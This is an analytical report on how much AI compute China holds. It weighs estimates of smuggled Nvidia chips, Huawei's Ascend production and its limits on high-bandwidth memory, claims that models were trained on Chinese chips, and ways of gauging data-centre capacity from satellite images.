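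The rules for naming a partner country could matter much more. China's import statistics list the country where the goods were made, while an exporter reports the destination it knows about. If a trader in Hong Kong bought servers made in Malaysia and sold them to Shanghai, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong and China would record an import from Malaysia, without anyone having lied. The two countries could also have classified the same machines differently, one as servers and the other as parts, or Malaysia might have left out goods that passed through a free-trade zone.

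The origin rule can also hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan that passed through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so this comparison would miss it. It would also miss goods misdeclared on both export and import.

Rising computer imports into Malaysia are weak evidence of smuggling, because the country's growing data-centre industry has plenty of use for them. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. At $37,500 per chip, a month of imports on that scale would contain about 50,000 chips and, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, draw about 70 megawatts. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put Malaysia's data-centre capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts, with another 3 gigawatts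 under development. This growth does not explain why some servers appear in China's customs records but not in Malaysia's.

Juniewicz's description of the data as "consistent with" smuggling seems right. Some of the trade certainly took this route. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was later found in Shanghai (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. This establishes the pattern but gives almost no indication of its scale, because the shipments were worth only $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one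 server.

Not all diverted chips stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, including at least one that says it obtained them from Malaysia.

### The import explorer

About 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China, according to an estimate from an import explorer that Epoch AI released in October 2026. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, so the 10% includes the chips China makes itself.

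The result fits other counts. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of domestic chips. The total, 1.8 million, is 9% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated worldwide. These estimates share some data and cover different periods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It also does little to settle how many chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI's own range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put China's share between about 8% and 15%.

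### The alleged cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* is the most detailed public attempt to estimate smuggling. It begins with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted to China or gone missing. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | US indictment |
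| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | About 30,000 | Court documents and press reports |
| Total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 | |

Two cases account for about 90% of the compute. In one, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees directed $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary company, which sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that the intermediary could not have stored or used all the servers directed to it and that most of them went to China.

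The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The 50,000 in the table are the difference. Those chips could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or sold to somebody else. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's complex ownership may have ties to China, which is a reason for suspicion but isn't evidence of where the chips are.

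In November 2026 Singapore decided not to prosecute Huang Le, the person behind Megaspeed, but banned Huang from entering the country, according to Caixin. The US Justice and Commerce Departments said they would continue their own inquiries.

In the best-documented case, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China, which is less than 1% of the total. Most of the other allegations had yet to be proven in court when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026.

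### From cases to a total

Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations, and for smuggling that nobody has reported. It assumes that reporting is 80% accurate (90% interval 61–94%) and that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. A simple version of the calculation is:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

But Epoch AI's own median from this method is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the difference comes from its treatment of the two large cases. It doesn't assume that all the chips in the table reached China. For Supermicro it allows anything from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers, and for Megaspeed anything from none of the 50,000 chips to all of them. Using the middle of each range reduces Supermicro to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to 55,500:

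(106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 613,000 H100e

The remaining gap of about 80,000 probably comes from similar doubts about the smaller cases and from the exact shape of the distributions, since the median of a simulation can differ from the result of putting the middle values into a formula.

The detection rate affects the estimate far more than any other input. The second formula gives 1.5 million H100e at a detection rate of 10% and about 190,000 at 80%, close to the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. The report gives the range for this rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

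No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its assumed rate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who identify a company can use its records to find earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but rates for other crimes are weak evidence for an assumption that can change the estimate eightfold. There may also be other large cases that aren't yet public, because investigations take time. US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public.

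Using one rate for every case is also questionable. Dividing the Supermicro case by 25% implies that there were three more undetected schemes of the same size. Large schemes are probably easier to detect. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. If investigators had found half of the smuggling by large schemes and a tenth of that by small ones, the total would be about 500,000 H100e. If they had found all the large schemes, it would be about 370,000.

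### The resale estimate

Epoch AI also estimates the same total from sales by brokers in China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The American researchers Grunewald and Fist (2025) developed this method in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Journalists supplied most of the evidence. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising the chips online and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them, and spoke to 11. Sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000.

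Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers of smuggled chips operated in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ranges this wide, the midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 143,000. The full simulation gives a higher figure because a few very large sellers can add a lot to the total.

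The estimated number of sellers has a wider range for 2025, from 20 to 200, because journalists published fewer counts. Epoch AI also allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban of April to July. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million.

The method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its main weakness is that shops may claim to have chips they don't have. It may also count the same chips more than once if several brokers advertise them or sell them to each other before they reach a user. On the other hand, journalists could not have counted sellers who dealt only with customers they already knew.

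### The combined figure

Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them because they measure the same thing: a smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, even though Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight.

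The reason is that both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so a high draw raises the average by more than a low draw lowers it. Suppose two estimates can each be 200, 500 or 1,400 with equal probability, so that both have a median of 500. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results, with a median of 800.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because a very high draw from one rarely coincides with a very high draw from the other. That is justified if their errors are unrelated. But both rely on press investigations, and the Financial Times found that Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese market, so some of the same evidence may influence both. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

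The Malaysian customs gap is a partial check that doesn't rely on indictments or interviews. H100s cost about $25,000 each in the smaller cases for which Epoch AI gives a price, while the mixture of chips in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100e. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy between 130,000 and 180,000 H100e, a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000. If most of the gap is smuggling, it is more plausible that smuggling reached hundreds of thousands of H100e. The customs figure should not be added to the total, because the alleged cases may already include some of the same chips.

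### CNAS and ChinaTalk

The other two public estimates are lower, although all three ranges overlap. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 |
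|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates for 2025 differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. With ChinaTalk's mix, Epoch AI's estimate would have been about 400,000 H100e instead of 480,000. Epoch AI's assumption has some support, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available chip on the Chinese market.

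ChinaTalk estimates a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million, but it counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third of those chips were older A100s, which are less than a third as fast. With Epoch AI's conversion of their figure, the total would fall to about 415,000.

These estimates can change quickly. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. The interval was 176,000 to 565,000, which seems too narrow for an estimate that a single news story can change so much.

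People who quote the figures also confuse chips with H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That could be ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e, which equals far fewer chips, or Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, which equals 660,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk concludes that China illegally imported about as much compute as it bought legally. On Epoch AI's figures, smuggled compute was over 40% larger than legal purchases. Legal sales involved more chips, about four times as many as were smuggled on Epoch AI's estimate and about five times as many on ChinaTalk's. But most of the chips Nvidia sold legally were less powerful H20s, while smugglers had two years to bring in the most powerful chips available.

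Smuggling 660,000 H100e, the median estimate, would have taken around 950 shipments the size of the one Malaysia intercepted, or more than one a day for two years. That shipment was worth $12.2 million, which at the Supermicro price would be about 700 H100e. Such a flow is possible in a region that trades billions of dollars of servers a month, and some consignments were probably much larger. If the estimate is right, the few seizures so far can have stopped only a tiny part of the trade.

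None of the three estimates covers 2026, and the best evidence for that year is prices. The price of an H200 server had tripled by October, which suggests that supply had tightened or demand had grown, but the price alone doesn't show which. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Buyers who pay that much evidently can't get enough chips in other ways, but the offers also mean that restricted chips were still reaching the market.

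## Chinese chip production

Chips designed by Chinese companies provide about half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China. Customs records don't cover sales of these chips within China, and Huawei, which designs most of them, has no stock-market listing that would require it to disclose its sales. Analysts therefore estimate how many chips factories could produce at each stage of production.

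### From wafer to finished chip

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies and eight memory stacks.

Each of those dies covers about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so about 80 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Yield falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

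yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip that yields 70% to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. At the same defect density, a 910C die would yield only 18%. The yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for its 2026 Ascend 950. SMIC's true yields are uncertain, but this relationship helps explain why Huawei made the dies smaller.

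The scarcest ingredient sets the number of 910Cs:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2), (memory stacks ÷ 8) and packaging capacity

If SMIC devoted 20,000 wafers a month to the 910C, it would use a third of the advanced capacity that *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), forecast for SMIC in 2026. The analysis also forecast that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) would make about 2 million HBM stacks that year.

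Dies: 20,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.18 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.7 million chips

Memory: 2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

If packaging plants can handle a million chips, memory limits production to 250,000. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of those fail during packaging, which would leave 200,000. Doubling the memory supply would double this output, but twice as many wafers would not increase it. Dies would become the limit only if their yield fell below 3%.

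Shipments in a given year also depend on timing and stocks. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes CXMT reaches each year's forecast capacity only at the end of that year. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips using Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

Huawei could ship far more chips in 2025 than Chinese memory makers could support because of stockpiles of foreign-made dies and memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, produced over 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which bought them through another company in violation of export controls. Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls took effect. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of these to Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the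 compliance deadline.

### The memory bottleneck

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. It also assigns a memory source to each type of chip Huawei makes. The H100e figures for individual chips below are approximate conversions.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
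| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Korean stock and memory smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Half of these chips avoid the bottleneck because they do not use HBM. The 950PR has only 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, half as much as the 910C, so Huawei intends it for processing prompts. This requires more calculation and less memory traffic than generating answers.

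To estimate what remained of the old stock, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, went to Huawei, for a total of 166 million gigabytes. It then deducts about 122 million gigabytes for chips that Huawei had already made. After packaging losses, the remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2025 is enough for another 150,000. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, the old stock alone would have been enough for about 540,000.

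The 950DT figures now look too high. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed its HBM3, the memory generation the 950DT needs, to the second half of 2026. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming a supplier. Broker research summarised in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) puts volume supply of the 950DT at the end of 2026 or early 2027. Without any 950DTs, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 710,000 H100e.

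Smuggled memory is harder to estimate. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but the restrictions on a packaged chip depend on its processor. According to The Information, as summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), smugglers get Samsung and SK Hynix memory attached to processors too weak for any data centre. Couriers reportedly carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. The Information relied on smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain, and did not say how much memory was smuggled.

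Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory from the published revenues of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. It treats revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory and divides it by an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, had risen within a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors also received this higher price, using $15 would overestimate the volume about elevenfold.

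Huawei has brought forward its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. This won't add much compute while memory is scarce. The 960DT is about twice as fast as the 950DT, but it also uses twice as much memory (288 gigabytes) as the larger version of the 950DT, so a fixed supply of memory would yield about the same total compute with either chip. The Information reports that Huawei told some customers the 960DT would rely largely on Korean memory, and asked some to find their own memory.

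*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present a custom HBM design at a conference in February 2027. A design doesn't show that anyone can manufacture it in quantity. An HBM stack needs memory dies, a base die that routes signals, and packaging to join them. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that CXMT faces different obstacles with each.

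### Teardowns and prospectuses

In a teardown, specialists open a chip's package and examine the dies for features that identify the manufacturer. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the teardown company TechInsights, the US government and others had obtained Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Epoch AI cites a teardown that also found Samsung or SK Hynix memory in the 910C.

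Teardowns can establish where a part came from, but they are a poor guide to how many each company made. Even if ten randomly chosen chips all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still plausibly have made about a quarter of the total. In practice, investigators open whatever chips they can get, so the sample is even less reliable.

Die counts support the teardown findings. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips need 1.9 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that TSMC supplied. Huawei's sales up to that point therefore don't show that SMIC could make Ascend dies in volume. The Council on Foreign Relations suspected this when Huawei announced that the 950 would be slower than the 910C.

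Share prospectuses are most useful for tracking Huawei's smaller rivals. A company preparing to list has to describe its revenue, and often its products and customers, in more detail than it otherwise would. Baidu's Kunlunxin is among the companies preparing to list. ChinaTalk expects forthcoming prospectuses to improve its counts, which for several companies stop in mid-2025.

CXMT listed in July 2026. Liao's *CXMT IPO* describes a product range from ordinary server memory to the low-power type that probably goes into the 950PR, with HBM still to come. Downing's report four months later is consistent with this.

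### The count of domestic chips

ChinaTalk estimates that domestic chips total 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of that total, or 77%.

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 700,769 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
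| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 |

The other nine companies together sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but their chips average only 0.17 H100e each. Counting chips alone would put Huawei's share at about half.

ChinaTalk considers this count more reliable than its estimates of smuggled or rented chips, because company reports support much of it. They support less of the count for Huawei, the company that matters most. The count also uses "domestic" loosely, since it includes chips with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. It measures what Chinese companies designed and sold, and is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make alone.

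### Why the production estimates differ

| Source | Year | Chips | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | Not explained |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Not explained |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Huawei uses its stocks of foreign dies and memory |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | The same |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
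| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Over 5 million | Enough memory for every die |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in its high case | Growth from 2025 estimates |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chinese HBM, old stocks, smuggling and non-HBM memory |

The Commerce Department's figure for all Chinese AI chips may exclude those built around TSMC's dies, but the department's published statement doesn't make this clear. The Council on Foreign Relations also cites a SemiAnalysis figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. This appears to be SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, since its figure for 2025 was 805,000.

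Patel and colleagues' two forecasts for 2026 differ about twentyfold solely because they assume different supplies of memory. The higher figure, five million 910Cs, would equal about 3.9 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's expected output. It describes what SMIC's factories could support if the memory controls failed, and is not a prediction. It also depends on how many wafers SMIC gives Huawei. In one passage, they write that making "millions" of dies a month would take no more than 20,000 wafers a month, but 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million 910C dies even if none were defective. The claim holds if "millions" means a year's output.

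Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to Patel and colleagues' lower forecast. The two aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Epoch AI's total is much higher, mainly because it also counts the 950PR and chips made with leftover Korean memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use, but Huawei used it for the part of the work where it reduces performance least.

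Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is less than 4% as large, or at most 6% using the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favourable to Huawei. Excluding the delayed 950DT would lower the central estimate to about 3%. A year earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations used published roadmaps to project Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, even in its high case.

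Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply, it would make about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls that an implausible amount of memory to smuggle, worth over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost several hundred billion dollars.

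The compute gap of about 100 times in 2028, down from 200 in 2026, is the product of two ratios. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026, and would pair each gigabyte with 9 times as much compute as Huawei does, up from 2.7 times.

The second ratio is uncertain because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its 2028 chip, the Rubin Ultra, will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports gave a terabyte. With a terabyte per chip, the same memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips. Even at the extremes of its intervals, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, with 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

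### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei's defenders argue for comparing whole systems rather than single chips, as Liao does in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910C chips to work as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 processors. The Huawei system is about 1.7 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic and has 3.6 times as much memory, but it draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues think China can accept the higher power use because it has abundant electricity and few advanced chips.

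Linking chips can make a real difference to a single training run, in which thousands of them must constantly exchange results, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. Huawei's 2026 output would fill about 3,900 systems of 384 chips, while Nvidia's would fill about 82,000 of its racks. Liao asks how much useful work Huawei can get from its chips, whereas Epoch AI's 4% compares the total theoretical speed of Huawei's chips with that of Nvidia's. Better links can only reduce the gap between a chip's theoretical speed and the useful work it does. Even if every Ascend ran at 100% of its peak and every Nvidia chip at 40%, Huawei's total would rise only from 3.8% to 9.5% of Nvidia's.

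Larger systems also lose performance in new ways. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Every chip in a CloudMatrix can communicate with every other at full speed, but Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't maintain this across thousands of chips. Distant chips in a SuperPoD will have to share links, which may become congested. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network, but doesn't publish how much can cross from one half of the system to the other. Liao accepts that the stability and real utilisation of such systems remain unproven.

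### Models trained on Chinese chips

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their promised performance, and independent measurements are scarce. The best test is whether developers can train models on them, since training exposes faults in the chips, the software and the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek made an early attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

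Small training runs on Chinese chips now work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 128 910Cs for 800 steps without a skipped step or a numerical failure. Anyone with the same hardware could try to repeat the run, because the model is public. But each step covered 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run used at most 840 million tokens, while V4-Flash's pretraining used about 38,000 times as many.

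Meituan makes the far more ambitious claim that it trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips. It says it pretrained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model from scratch on more than 35 trillion tokens in a little over a month. The model averages 48 billion active parameters per token, so by the standard rule, pretraining would have taken about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

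Meituan also reported a steady rate of over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. At that rate 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which fits. The speed per chip is:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × 10^12 ÷ 86,400 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second

If Meituan's figures are right, its chips ran at about 18% of the 910B's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's H800s reached 35% of their own peak when training V3, and each did five times as much work as one of Meituan's chips, so Meituan's 50,000 chips did the work of about 10,000 H800s. These results are believable for a difficult platform, but Meituan supplied every input, so the calculation tests only whether its figures are consistent with each other.

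Meituan hasn't named the chip. The Chinese technology outlet 数智前线 says in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) that it learned the cluster consisted of Ascends. Tech Buzz China concludes that they were probably 910Bs, because Meituan said each had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes and the 910C has 128. But xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, notes that others also reason from memory size and infer 910Cs, since each of a 910C's two dies has 64 gigabytes. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, it had 25,000 910Cs. The cluster comes to between 17,000 and 19,000 H100e under either reading.

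China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX quickly confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0. This means that the hardware can run the finished model, but it isn't evidence that Meituan trained the model on Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted at launch that the parameters weren't yet available for checking. They are now, but nobody can tell from them which chips were used for training. No outsider has verified the training run, so the claim that it used Chinese chips rests on Meituan's detailed account, an anonymous confirmation that the chips were Ascends, and calculations showing that it is feasible.

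Other companies make similar claims with less detail. 数智前线 reports that iFlytek, a speech-technology company, trained its models on a cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips, and that Baidu trained versions of its Ernie model on Kunlunxin chips. A large internet company that buys Cambricon's chips told 数智前线 that it uses them only to run models, not to train large ones.

### The DeepSeek leak

In July 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private, and a transcript later spread online. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public. This report makes it very likely that the meeting took place and that something leaked, but the transcript may still contain errors or additions.

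According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Tech Buzz China checked this ratio and found that a Blackwell chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascends when running models, but eight to ten when training the largest ones. Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for running models. This is weak evidence that the remark is genuine, since anyone could have worked out a similar ratio from published specifications.

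The quantity is also plausible, since 16,000 chips are about 1% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If they are 950s, they amount to roughly 8,000 H100e. Tech Buzz China calculates that the chips could handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training. However, the remark describes an allocation and doesn't show whether the chips were delivered or what DeepSeek used to train V4.

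Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but did not establish which stage. 数智前线 cites reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia hardware. Both could be true if DeepSeek used Ascend chips only for post-training. DeepSeek is unlikely to have pretrained V4 on the Ascend 950, because Huawei began mass-producing that chip in early 2026 and DeepSeek released V4 that April.

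## Satellite images of data centres

Sales and production estimates suggest how many chips China has, but not where they are or whether they have been switched on. Satellite images can help with both. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large AI data centre needs so much cooling equipment that most of it usually stands outdoors, where analysts can count it. They use the count to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and then how many chips might be inside. They can't see the chips, so they often have to assume which type the owner installed, and that assumption can change the estimated number of chips threefold.

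### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation compiles its database of AI data centres, the most detailed public source of such estimates. Its staff find most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. They find some by accident, as when they were studying a Meta campus in Ohio and noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same business park.

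If analysts know only the city or county where a data centre is located, they search for it in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. These images are too coarse to show equipment, but new ones appear often enough to date when land was cleared and roofs were finished. To see the equipment, analysts buy commercial images, preferably with pixels no more than 30 centimetres across, in which they can count individual fans.

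From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's staff look for three features that together set it apart:

- Cooling units are boxes or towers with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- Backup generators are rows of narrower boxes along the walls, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered in electrical equipment. In China it is often inside a plain rectangular building, so an analyst has to look for the cables coming out.

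According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data centre. The study compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with their owners' announcements, and found that official timelines were not reliable on their own. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so its favourable assessment of the method isn't independent.

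The study also responds to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips at a site, their type or their power consumption. According to the study, images cannot show the chips but are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then mostly supports the study on power, but images still reveal little about chip type.

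### From fans to chips

The first calculation gives a site's IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the capacity of one unit, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans.

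A Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. This is close to the figure derived from a permit for the site, which lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts. The estimate depends on careful measurement, however. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a 5.5-metre fan is about 18 pixels wide. If capacity is proportional to fan area, misjudging the width by one pixel changes the estimate by about 11%.

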